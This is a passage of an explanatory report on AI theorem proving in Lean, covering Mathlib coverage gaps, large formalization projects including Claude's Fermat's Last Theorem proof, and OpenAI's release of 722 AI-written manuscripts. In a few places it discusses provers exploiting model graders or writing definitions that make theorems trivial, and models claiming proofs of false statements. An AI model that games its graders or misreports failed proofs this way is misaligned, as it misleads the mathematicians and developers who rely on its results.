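$$0.1\times 0.5^5\approx 0.003$$

If attempts are independent, 64 attempts will almost certainly include a success on the first theorem but have only an 18% chance of including one on the second. Extra attempts may help even less in practice. When Arnal and colleagues ran two models three times each on 72 tasks, each model got the same result in all three runs on 69 of the tasks.

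A prover rewarded only by Lean learns nothing from theorems it never proves, so most of its training will come from fields that Mathlib covers well. Those fields also supply more of the human proofs that provers such as AlphaProof train on.

A developer can reduce the problem by rewarding the prover for each missing lemma it proves, much as DeepSeek did with subgoals. This doesn't work for missing definitions, because Lean can't check whether a new definition means what mathematicians intend. A prover rewarded for every theorem it proved about its own definitions could write definitions that made the theorems trivial.

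Benchmarks can hide these gaps. *FormalProofBench* (2026) includes only problems that its developers could state and prove with the current Mathlib. The Lean FRO also asks for problems that mostly use existing definitions for its leaderboard, Lean Eval. These are sensible rules for a test of proving, but a prover could do well on both and still be unable to work in a field that Mathlib barely covers.

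A model grader can reward proofs in any field, including those with no Lean definitions. The informal proofs in *FATE* show why this is useful, since correct reasoning gets no reward from Lean if the prover can't write it as valid code. However, the grader may be less accurate in fields its training covered poorly.

There is little direct evidence on whether a language-model grader's accuracy varies by field. GPT-5 graded undergraduate Putnam proofs less accurately than the main set of proofs in *The Open Proof Corpus*, but the two sets differ in difficulty as well as in subject. A fair test would give a grader proofs from several fields that experts find equally hard to judge. If accuracy does vary, then in an unfamiliar field Lean would give the prover almost no reward, while the grader would give it many rewards, some of them for wrong proofs.

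### How fast are the gaps closing?

Mathlib gained about 29,000 theorems in 2021 and has added roughly 45,000 a year since. Human reviewers check each contribution, which limits how fast the library can grow. AI companies now produce Lean code outside Mathlib at a far faster rate.

The largest example is in algebraic geometry. In November 2026 Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had formalized the Stacks Project, which Johan de Jong of Columbia University started in 2005. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the agents turned the project's roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean. That is about seven times as many lines as Mathlib has. Ashvin Swaminathan of Axiom said algebraic geometry had been a "huge black hole" in formalized mathematics.

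The code has about 2,100 lines per page of the original. *M2F* (2026) describes a system that turned 479 pages, including textbook material on real and convex analysis, into 153,853 lines, or about 320 per page. The Stacks Project may need more lines because its pages are denser and depend on more missing material. AI-written code may also be repetitive, but we can't tell from line counts how much of the difference is due to repetition.

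Whether the definitions are correct is a more important question. Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, told Mehta that the definitions shouldn't "fight with each other". Lean can check that they work together in the proofs, but not that each one matches the Stacks Project. No independent review of the definitions seems to have appeared by early December. One would be worthwhile, since Lean users found fatal errors in some of Meta's textbook formalizations. Reviewers could begin with objects that Mathlib also defines, such as schemes, and prove that the two definitions agree.

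*Гипотеза Римана* reports that in late November Axiom announced a new proof of a 1974 theorem by Pierre Deligne. The proof drew on the company's own library of formalized mathematics. Axiom also extended Alpöge's result to zeta functions of two large classes of number fields, in about 1.33 million lines of Lean.

For the extension, however, Axiom added three published theorems as axioms instead of proving them in Lean. This quickly gets around a gap in the library, but the result then depends on those theorems being true and on Axiom having stated them correctly. By Rute's rule that each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust, three would make it eight times as hard. Neither result had gone through a full independent review.

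Other projects build libraries in the open. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative launched one called Tau Ceti with academic and industry partners in July 2026. AI systems write the entire library, but people decide what it should cover. Their plans include partial differential equations, an important class of algebraic groups, and theories used to study knots. AI reviewers check each contribution for wrong formalizations and empty statements, following rules that people wrote.

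Tau Ceti's description calls AI-written definitions "a priori, untrustworthy". Its developers hope people will trust these definitions more as new theorems build on them and connect them to the rest of mathematics, which is how Mathlib's zeta function gained credibility. This takes longer than a single review, and how much it helps depends on whether a wrong definition would make the new theorems false or impossible to prove.

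There are early signs that the approach can save work. Mathlib lacked much of the geometric analysis needed for *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) when the project began. By October, the project's code included material adapted from Tau Ceti and several other Lean projects. The timeline on Lean FRO's *About* page also lists new libraries for statistics and economic theory.

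*Lean Pool* (2026) describes an archive of separate Lean projects that AI agents find and maintain. When Mathlib changes, an agent updates the archive and repairs whatever no longer compiles. This had happened six times by September 2026. Without such maintenance, the theorems in any large library gradually become unusable with current versions of Lean.

### Correct code that is hard to reuse

A Lean proof can be correct and still add little to a library. The earlier proof about odd squares defined its own `IsOdd`, although Mathlib already has a definition called `Odd`. With Mathlib's version, the theorem has a one-line proof:

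```lean
example (n : ℤ) (h : Odd n) : Odd (n * n) := h.mul h
```

The proof uses Mathlib's theorem that a product of odd numbers is odd. That theorem also holds in many other number systems, while the theorem about `IsOdd` covers only natural numbers. Anyone using both definitions together would first have to prove that they agree. In a library with thousands of such duplicates, this extra work could take up much of the time the library was supposed to save.

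Correctness tests don't discourage this. Lean Eval accepts any solution that passes Comparator, and in July 2026 it received a 1.2-million-line submission for a problem about distances between points. *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) draws the conclusion in its title from an analysis of nine Lean repositories.

Mathlib's reviewers send back contributions that duplicate existing results or are not general enough. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) tested whether language models could help with this, using 218 pairs of Lean declarations from past contributions to Mathlib. Each pair contained the version the contributor first submitted and the version Mathlib accepted after review.

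A model scored each version separately for its use of the library, use of automation, clarity, quality of the statement, and fit with Mathlib's conventions. It could search Mathlib as it stood at the time of the contribution. Caldwell counted a success if the accepted version got the higher total, so guessing would succeed about half the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, succeeding on 80.8% of pairs at about $1.39 per pair. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worst, succeeding on 63.5%, but cost only 3 cents per pair.

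In one pair, the contributor's first version re-proved a result already in Mathlib, and the accepted version replaced that proof with a single line. All six models marked down the first version in every run. One of them searched the library, found the existing theorem and quoted it. An ordinary style checker couldn't have caught the duplication, because it doesn't analyze what a theorem means.

The models were much less consistent overall. When Caldwell reran a model on the same pairs, between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts changed. Sonnet 5's score may also be too high, because Caldwell had used it to choose pairs with significant differences. The accepted versions are public, so the models may also have seen them in training. These results support using a model to point out possible problems to a human reviewer, but not letting it decide alone what enters Mathlib.

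Caldwell also suggests using the scores as a reward, so that provers learn to write better library code. A prover might then learn to exploit the judge, as it could with any model grader. If Lean still had to accept every proof, a false theorem couldn't pass, but the judge could approve a wrong definition, which Lean can't reject.

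## What have large formalization projects taught about trust?

Long before AI systems wrote millions of lines of Lean, people spent years formalizing a few famous proofs by hand. Some wanted to settle doubts about a proof, and others wanted to see whether a theorem that nobody doubted could be formalized.

### Proofs too long to referee

The Kepler conjecture says that the usual way of stacking oranges in a supermarket is the densest possible, as Bailey (2026) explains in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem*. Hales and Ferguson reduced the problem to a long but finite list of arrangements and used a computer to show that none was denser. The twelve referees could follow the written argument but had no practical way to check all the calculations, and they ended up 99% sure that the proof was correct. The *Annals* published it in 2005 anyway.

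Hales had already started a project to formalize the whole proof, including the calculations. It ran from 2003 to August 2014, used the older proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle, and produced a paper with 22 authors. Checking one large group of inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours. The project is the clearest case of formalization settling something that refereeing couldn't, because the obstacle was the amount of checking rather than the difficulty of any one step.

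The odd order theorem shows how much work such certainty used to take. The theorem is that every finite group with an odd number of members is solvable, which roughly means that it can be built from simple commutative pieces. Walter Feit and John Thompson published a 255-page proof in 1963, and hardly anyone doubted it. Georges Gonthier's team took six years to formalize it in the proof assistant Coq, finishing in September 2012 with about 170,000 lines of code. The team spent much of that time building libraries of basic algebra that Feit and Thompson could take for granted.

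### An author who doubted his own proof

In 2019 Peter Scholze and Dustin Clausen proved a theorem about liquid vector spaces, which they had introduced to bring algebraic methods into real analysis. The argument was so intricate that Scholze wasn't sure anyone else had checked the details. In December 2020 he publicly asked for a formalization, and the project became known as the Liquid Tensor Experiment.

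Johan Commelin led the team that formalized the theorem in Lean. They had verified the part that worried Scholze by June 2021 and finished the rest in July 2022. The project taught Scholze more than Lean's confirmation alone would have. The team kept asking him exactly what each step needed, and in answering he came to see that the proof works by turning a hard problem about the real numbers into an easier one about the integers. Commelin also found a simpler substitute for one of the proof's heavier tools.

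### Work from strangers

The Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture concerns sets that barely grow when you add their members together. In November 2023, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao proved it for sets of strings of 0s and 1s, where strings are added position by position without carrying. They showed that if the set of all sums of two members of such a set A has at most K times as many members as A, then at most 2K¹² shifted copies of some subgroup no larger than A will cover A.

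Tao organized a Lean formalization within days, and about two dozen people finished it in three weeks. They worked from a blueprint, a document that breaks a proof into small statements and shows which depend on which. A volunteer could prove one statement without understanding the rest. Tao didn't have to know the volunteers or judge their competence, because Lean rejected any proof that didn't work. He and his colleagues only had to make sure the statements were the right ones.

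### The errors they found

None of these projects overturned the theorem it set out to check. When another team formally checked the Kepler proof's list of 5,128 possible configurations, they found that it was complete and that 2,771 would have been enough.

The Liquid Tensor team found one gap that briefly worried Scholze. His proof assumed that a set of numbers must contain its greatest lower bound. This can fail. For example, the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3, … have greatest lower bound 0, but none of them is 0. Small changes to the argument fixed the gap, which Scholze thought an ordinary reader would probably have missed. Tao made a similar slip in a paper he formalized in October 2023, where an expression divided by zero when n = 3 and k = 2. The fix changed only some constants.

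In 2024, during work connected with Kevin Buzzard's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández found that a 1965 paper by Norbert Roby relied on a false lemma. Later mathematicians had built a major theory in number theory on the paper's results, and nobody seems to have noticed the error for almost sixty years. Experts soon found another proof in the literature, so the theory survived.

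These examples suggest that errors in well-known proofs are common but usually repairable. They are weaker evidence about ordinary papers, because people choose famous theorems to formalize, and experts have usually studied those proofs far more closely than most.

### How people came to trust the definitions

The final statement of the Liquid Tensor Experiment used several definitions that few mathematicians knew, and fewer still knew in Lean. The team arranged the main theorem so that people could read it without the proof. They also collected simple facts about each important definition to test it, as Formal Conjectures does.

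Using a definition in later proofs gives a different kind of evidence that it is correct, as it did for Mathlib's zeta function. Gonthier's team relied on its own definitions of groups, matrices and polynomials in thousands of lemmas.

Some theorems need very little of either. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Without its proof, it looks like this in Lean:

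```lean
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b)
    (hc : 0 < c) (hn : 2 < n) : a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

To trust the Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, a reader only has to trust Lean's definitions of the natural numbers, addition and powers. The known proofs use far more complicated objects, such as modular curves and Galois representations, but none of these appears in the statement.

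### Sphere packing

In 2016 Maryna Viazovska solved the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions by proving that no packing of equal spheres fills more than π⁴/384 of space, or about 25%. Sidharth Hariharan and Viazovska started a Lean formalization in March 2024. They and several colleagues wrote a blueprint, the main definitions and many of the proofs.

In February 2026 Gauss, an AI system from Math, Inc., finished the remaining proofs for the eight-dimensional theorem. It then formalized the 24-dimensional result in about two weeks, with much less human work to build on. The code was about 200,000 lines long, more than Gonthier's team wrote in six years. Before Gauss started, people had settled what it had to prove, at least for the eight-dimensional theorem.

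### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Peer review worked well for Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, and two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired it and published the corrected proof in 1995. Buzzard's team at Imperial College London began formalizing a more modern version of the proof in 2024. According to Science News' *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that*, the aim wasn't to resolve the problem, because mathematicians had long accepted the theorem.

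In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had formalized a complete proof in 11 days. The two projects had different aims:

| | Imperial College project | Anthropic's run |
|---|---|---|
| Period | October 2024 to September 2029, as planned | 7 to 17 August 2026 |
| Resources | £1 million | About 6 billion output tokens, at an undisclosed cost |
| Goal | Reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s | Prove it from Lean's three standard axioms |
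| Argument | A modern proof | A 1995 exposition of Wiles's proof |
| Use of the code | Reusable parts go into Mathlib | Not in a form Mathlib would accept |

The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* supports the 11-day figure, though that figure covers only the successful run. The agents started in the early hours of 7 August, and the platform marked the theorem proved at 10:01 p.m. on 17 August. Several earlier attempts had failed when the agents lost track of the project, but they contributed about 7% of the final code, excluding generated boilerplate. That is roughly 700,000 lines, or four times the whole odd order proof. The final checks came after the 11 days. The dates come from Anthropic, and Buzzard was careful to attribute the figure to the company's researchers.

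The agents also drew on a lot of human work, adapting 106 files from the Imperial project and from an earlier formalization of a special case. In his Xena blog post *FLT* (2026), Buzzard explains that Anthropic's main argument covers only prime exponents of 17 and above. The earlier formalization covers all "regular" odd primes, which include every odd prime below 37. Together with Fermat's proof for n = 4, these results cover every exponent above 2, because every whole number above 2 is divisible by 4 or by an odd prime.

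Buzzard wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his £1 million. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) used OpenAI's public prices to estimate that the 130 billion tokens behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof cost $6 million to $10 million. At that rate, 6 billion tokens would cost about $280,000 to $460,000. But this figure leaves out everything the agents read, the failed attempts, and the computers that ran Lean, so the total could be much higher.

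### Strangers who are programs

The earlier attempts failed partly because the agents stopped collaborating effectively. The successful one used Prove2Me, a platform built by DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026) describes the platform as a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. This is close to a blueprint, except that the agents wrote the statements as they went along. They proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,511 of them.

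Before anyone tried to prove a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true. On the last evening, one agent approved a lemma that cancelled a multiplication where this isn't valid. On a 12-hour clock, for example, doubling 3 and doubling 9 both give 6, although 3 and 9 are different. Another agent objected, and the first admitted the error. Without the objection, the agents might have wasted time on the lemma, but a false lemma couldn't have passed Lean's final check.

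Prove2Me's "Proved" label was weaker than that check. To save time, the platform tested each proof separately and assumed the statements it relied on. If one agent had proved A from B and another had proved B from A, both proofs could have passed without establishing either statement. One Claude agent therefore told the team that night to describe the theorem as "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

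Anthropic recompiled all 29,511 theorems the next morning and built them as a single Lean project the day after. Comparator then confirmed the statement and replayed the proof through Lean's kernel. A second checker, nanoda, also accepted the proof, which was valuable because Lean still had the bug that Trail of Bits used for its bogus proof of the same theorem. Buzzard also compiled the code and ran Comparator himself. His check was the most important one for outsiders because they no longer had to take Anthropic's word for the result.

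### When nobody has read the code

Reading the 29,511 statements alone would take about 61 eight-hour days at one statement a minute. The proofs run to 13 million lines. Anthropic removed the agents' comments before publication because the comments mixed mathematics with project bookkeeping. Anthropic states in its documentation that the code "has not been refereed as mathematics".

This matters surprisingly little for the truth of Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is short, the kernel doesn't become less accurate as a proof gets longer, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. Hales needed more than a decade to get this kind of certainty about Kepler's conjecture.

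Checking statements and definitions matters more for the intermediate theorems. The code contains results named after Barry Mazur, Kenneth Ribet and Wiles, but Anthropic proved only the special cases it needed. According to the documentation, none "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem". Some definitions apply to a particular equation for a curve rather than to the curve itself. Anyone using these results elsewhere would have to read their statements and definitions closely. Outside use has given people confidence in Mathlib's definitions, but these definitions have had little of it.

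Anthropic's files are also awkward to build on. According to Claude's own assessment, written two weeks later, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word. One basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. After an upgrade to a newer version of Lean, 19% of the proof files needed individual repair.

AI formalization may also reveal fewer errors in papers than the old projects did. When people got stuck formalizing a proof, they asked the author or wrote about the problem. An AI system can simply find another route, as GPT-6 Astra did with the wrong factorization of a cubic. Anthropic's timeline describes mistakes that the agents made, but none in the papers they followed. Buzzard still hopes that machines will "ruthlessly flag" incomplete arguments in his field, where some papers rely on results "known to the experts". For that to happen,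 developers would have to ask for a list of gaps as well as a finished proof.

Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem did not teach anyone what Scholze learned from his experiment. Buzzard had already been 99.9% sure of the theorem, and he wrote on the Xena blog that the work tells us "essentially nothing" mathematically. He was impressed by how much of the literature an AI system could now formalize.

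### Is certainty enough?

Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published on 11 September 2026, contains a declaration by 25 Fields Medalists, including Tao, Scholze and Viazovska. It came days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. The declaration criticizes AI companies for making problem-solving the goal, when it is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding, but doesn't dispute the correctness of AI proofs.

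This resembles the problem with rewards in training. A solution to a famous problem used to be good evidence of new ideas, because people could rarely find one without them. They then spent years explaining and simplifying those ideas until students could learn them. If an AI system works directly towards the solution, the solution is weaker evidence of new ideas, even when the proof is right. Hugo Duminil-Copin, another signatory, compared this to flying someone to the top of Everest, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*.

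James Maynard of Oxford, who also signed, told NPR it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from OpenAI's 166-page paper. Few mathematicians doubted the result, because the Lean code compiled. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown thought the proof could help the field after "some serious re-writing". OpenAI responded by setting up an advisory group of mathematicians to help review and explain new results, but said the group wouldn't advise on how fast the company pursues them.

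The Clay Institute's rules also require general acceptance by mathematicians, not just correctness. Lean can't satisfy that condition, though its verdict can influence mathematicians. It isn't clear whether they have to understand a proof to accept it, or only believe it. The Lean community was fully confident in Alpöge's proof within a day, long before most people could have followed the argument. But the rules also require the institute's advisers to consider whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, whose authors can share the prize, and somebody has to understand the proof to decide that.

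Gowers didn't sign the declaration, but *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) begins with a good example of what people can gain from a problem they don't solve. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the differences between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27 and 64 have differences 7, 19 and 37. Those numbers have differences 12 and 18, which differ by 6. He found that taking differences of nth powers n times always gives the constant n!, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6.

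Proofs and Prompts published two replies to the declaration in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the purpose of mathematics. But he points out that universities and journals have long rewarded people for producing results, so he finds it strange to blame machines for doing this efficiently. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians already use theorems they haven't fully understood. He thinks they can build on a verified machine proof now and work out together what it means, as they have with very long human proofs.

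Claude's Fermat proof is a small example of such later study. On the sixth day, a human reviewer remarked that the agents hadn't used the usually cited argument for one of Mazur's theorems. Claude reread the finished statements and concluded that the proof followed a 1977 paper instead of the better-known 1978 one. Anthropic hasn't independently verified this account, but the question was answerable because the whole argument was available to inspect.

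That proof followed published work, so its readers already knew what to look for. A proof with new ideas would be harder to interpret, and according to the declaration, such ideas need mathematicians who are willing to develop them. The first person to solve a problem usually gets most of the credit, so others have less reason to spend years explaining a machine's solution. Buzzard's grant still pays him to write a guide for exploring the modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he doubts that Anthropic will write one.

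## Why have the laboratories bet on different routes?

AI companies disagree about whether to train provers on whether Lean accepts a formal proof or on grades given to proofs written in ordinary prose. Most of them hope to use the same models or training methods for other work, and their choice depends partly on what that work is.

### The case for Lean

Harmonic, Axiom Math and Math, Inc. build on Lean because its users don't have to trust the model that wrote a proof. The choice also makes commercial sense, because a start-up would struggle to compete with OpenAI or Google on general-purpose models but can offer a guarantee that a proof in prose doesn't provide. Companies that need reliable software might pay for the same kind of guarantee.

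Lean's output is also a convenient training reward, which once attracted OpenAI to it. In 2022 the company built a Lean prover that trained on its own successful proofs and gradually moved on to harder statements. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* compared formal mathematics to games, where AI had done very well, because in both a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. The prover raised the best score on the miniF2F benchmark from 29.3% to 41.2%.

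ByteDance gave a similar reason for Seed-Prover in 2025, arguing that Lean provides a clear training signal, which proofs in prose lack. ByteDance makes most of its money from apps such as TikTok, so Seed-Prover is probably worth more to it as research and publicity than as a product.

### Why OpenAI moved to prose

By 2025 OpenAI's Olympiad team preferred prose proofs because they wanted methods that would work outside mathematics. In a post that Willison quotes, Sébastien Bubeck stressed that the model had used "no tools no nothing". Lean makes proofs easier to trust, so a company that mainly wanted trustworthy proofs would have little reason to boast about working without tools. But OpenAI sells a general assistant, and most of what people ask ChatGPT to do can't be checked by anything like Lean's kernel.

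OpenAI also benefits from the publicity. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) suggests that research-level mathematics could make OpenAI's models seem close to artificial general intelligence, AI that surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. That would help the company's planned stock market launch, in which it reportedly hopes to be valued at up to $1.4 trillion. Mathematicians are potential customers too. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions a program that gives 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to the company's best ChatGPT models.

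### Companies that use both

Google DeepMind has worked on both routes. Luong and Lockhart presented Gemini's 2025 prose proofs as an advance on AlphaProof's slower work in Lean, but also said that Google was still developing its formal systems and that future agents would combine fluent prose with formally verified reasoning. Google sells Gemini and can afford to pursue both routes.

DeepSeek published its Lean prover only seven months before DeepSeekMath-V2, its informal prover. Shao and colleagues expected progress on informal proofs to help Lean provers too, and they don't present their system as a rejection of Lean. They say better informal reasoning had already helped Lean provers find more valid proofs with the same amount of computing, even though nobody had trained that reasoning specifically for proofs. They hoped eventually to combine "informal insights and formal guarantees".

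Shao and colleagues also wanted a grader that could work on open problems, which have no reference solution. People can find mistakes in a proof without one, and the team thought a model could learn to do the same. They called Google's 2025 gold medal an "existence proof" that language models can verify complex proofs. The medal doesn't establish this, because Google never said that a model grader had supplied its rewards. The experts' marks for DeepSeek's own proofs are better evidence for the claim.

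DeepSeek lets anyone use DeepSeekMath-V2, so its commercial gain is mostly indirect, through reputation and new users.

Anthropic's best-known mathematical results come from Claude, a general model that writes Lean. Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem and helped Alpöge prove the Riemann Hypothesis. Anthropic also sells Claude to programmers, and a long Lean project is much like a large software project, because in both, agents edit files, run a compiler and fix errors. Success with Lean therefore helps Anthropic market Claude to programmers.

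### Does practice on informal proofs help elsewhere?

OpenAI's hope could come true in two ways. Its training methods might work in other fields. For instance, a grader with a set of marking rules could score legal arguments instead of proofs. Or the skill might carry over, so that a model trained to find gaps in proofs would also notice gaps in legal arguments.

There is some evidence that the skill carries over to programming. In August 2025 Noam Brown said that the Olympiad model, unchanged, was also OpenAI's best model for programming contests. But the model had trained on much more than proofs, so other training may explain its success. A program can also check contest code by running it on test cases, so the result is weak evidence about tasks that no program can check.

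DeepSeek tested DeepSeekMath-V2 only on mathematics. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Researchers could learn more about whether training on proofs helps in other fields by training one copy of a model on graded proofs and another on problems with known answers, then comparing them on work in law or medicine. Experts would have to judge that work, because a model judge might reward arguments that only sound more rigorous. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

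### Does practice in Lean help elsewhere?

Proving that a program works correctly is close to what Lean provers already do, because the claim is a theorem that Lean can check, as in the proofs about the checker con-leche. Training on mathematics could therefore plausibly help with software.

However, someone first has to state what the program should do. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that sorts a list and specifies only that its output must be in increasing order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. People can check the Lean statement of a famous conjecture against the literature on it, but there is usually no comparable literature for a company's billing system.

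Someone could test the start-ups' hope by giving the same large, real-world program to a prover trained on mathematics and to a general model of similar strength. Without such a comparison, a prover's success with software doesn't show that its mathematical training caused that success.

The evidence on whether Lean helps with informal reasoning is mixed. Jiang and colleagues found in their work on FATE that a specialized Lean prover could be worse than general-purpose models at reflecting on its own reasoning, which made its informal mathematics less accurate. But the small grader in *LeanPRM* got better at judging prose after training on labels from Lean. Lean may therefore be useful for training graders of informal proofs even if practice in Lean doesn't improve a prover's own prose.

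General-purpose models have also become very good at Lean. In the AlphaProof Nexus experiments, Gemini with feedback from Lean did far better than AlphaProof alone, and GPT-6 Astra completed most of the tasks in AutoformBench. Google and OpenAI haven't disclosed how much Lean was in these models' training data, so we can't attribute their skill to training on prose proofs. Still, these results weaken the case for building a prover that works only in Lean.

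### Searching in prose and finishing in Lean

Companies that started on different routes now often search for a proof in prose and then translate it into Lean. Prose lets a model try an idea without filling in every detail, and Lean can check the details of the few ideas that seem to work. The translation can take much less work than the search. For OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, the search took days and thousands of agents, while Astra produced the Lean version in less than a day.

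OpenAI encountered the difficulty of checking proofs written only in prose in February 2026, when it attempted the ten research problems in the first round of First Proof. Unlike contest problems, these required complete arguments in specialized fields. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that the correctness of such arguments "is hard to establish without expert review".

OpenAI added Lean formalizations when it announced ten new results in August. According to the company's description, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an early version of Astra found the arguments, people worked with it to write the manuscripts, and the model then formalized the results. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost customers about $2,000.

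Lean couldn't settle who deserved credit for the ideas. Experts who read the manuscripts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas from other mathematicians without citing them properly. OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade.

Companies that began with Lean now make more use of prose. Harmonic's Aristotle drafts its lemmas in prose before translating them into Lean. ByteDance wrote in its Seed-Prover 1.5 paper that models had made significant progress on informal proofs, while proving in Lean remained difficult and took a lot of computation. It therefore used informal proofs to guide its Lean prover.

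### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The largest test of this combined approach began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published hundreds of manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI expanded its tests on open problems because its models had reached the top of its existing mathematics benchmarks. Most results came from one fixed procedure and each used, on average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing.

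Accounts of the release give several different totals:

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 4,000 | Problems that OpenAI gave the model |
| 722 | Manuscripts published on 6 October |
| 719 | Manuscripts left after OpenAI withdrew three |
| 372 | Families of related results |
| 706 | "Significant results", according to Understanding AI, which doesn't explain the figure |

A family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so 722 manuscripts don't mean 722 solved problems.

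OpenAI published many of the manuscripts without a Lean proof and warned that some of the results without one could contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to OpenAI's repository. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said that about half of the results had not been fully verified. The two figures may use different definitions or dates.

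These results need careful checking because OpenAI selected them from so many attempts. Suppose the model had written a wrong proof for each of the roughly 3,600 problems it didn't solve, and OpenAI's checks had missed 1% of them. The release would then include about 36 wrong results. The number could be much lower if the model usually reported failure instead of giving a wrong proof. Andrew Sutherland has asked OpenAI to also publish the problems the model didn't solve, which would help outsiders estimate how selective the release was.

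The instructions may also have discouraged the model from admitting failure. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI didn't publish its prompts, but *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a line telling the model that even for an open problem, "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution". Encouragement might help a model keep trying, but BrokenArXiv showed that many models already claim to prove false statements.

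The model may have generated some of the problems itself. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that a few questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. Infobae reports that the mathematicians suspected the model was the source, and that OpenAI didn't respond when the magazine asked about it. If the model did generate these questions, people still have to decide whether they were worth answering.

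### What outside reviewers have found

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Fakti reports that OpenAI says it found the error in an internal audit, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding it.

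Thezvi points out that none of the three manuscripts OpenAI withdrew had a Lean proof. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts, repairing some of the proofs and correcting some of the claims. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have released the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts (about 2.4%) within days. Some of the revisions were minor and people had read only a small part of the collection, so this percentage isn't an error rate. Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his area of number theory. He told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, and that he expected mathematicians to take time to accept the results.

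Thezvi argues that the model's own checking must be fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few have succeeded. This is some evidence, especially for the most famous results, but it is weaker for manuscripts that experts find hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the manuscripts as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive about the ones he looked at, which he thought cited other mathematicians' work better. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs not yet checked in Lean.

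A mathematician writing in Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models, about the release. The model's reply described at least one of the prominent results as "a serious hallucination". This could be a false rejection, since a weaker model may reject a correct theorem because it is unexpected.

OpenAI's model generated a manuscript with a claimed proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The Riemann Hypothesis implies this, because it allows no zeros with real part greater than 1/2. Alpöge's Lean proof of the hypothesis, published six weeks later, therefore confirms the statement. It doesn't show whether the manuscript's argument is correct, and that argument could still contain a mistake or a useful new idea.

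The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted hasn't endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times. Another group, the Association for Human Mathematics, called the release a demonstration of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with the company.

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October, Hindustan Times reports. It released the model's proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to turn in every direction, and its disproof of a well-known hypothesis about the speed of algorithms. The third result was a claimed proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. Proving this is part of another Millennium Prize problem.

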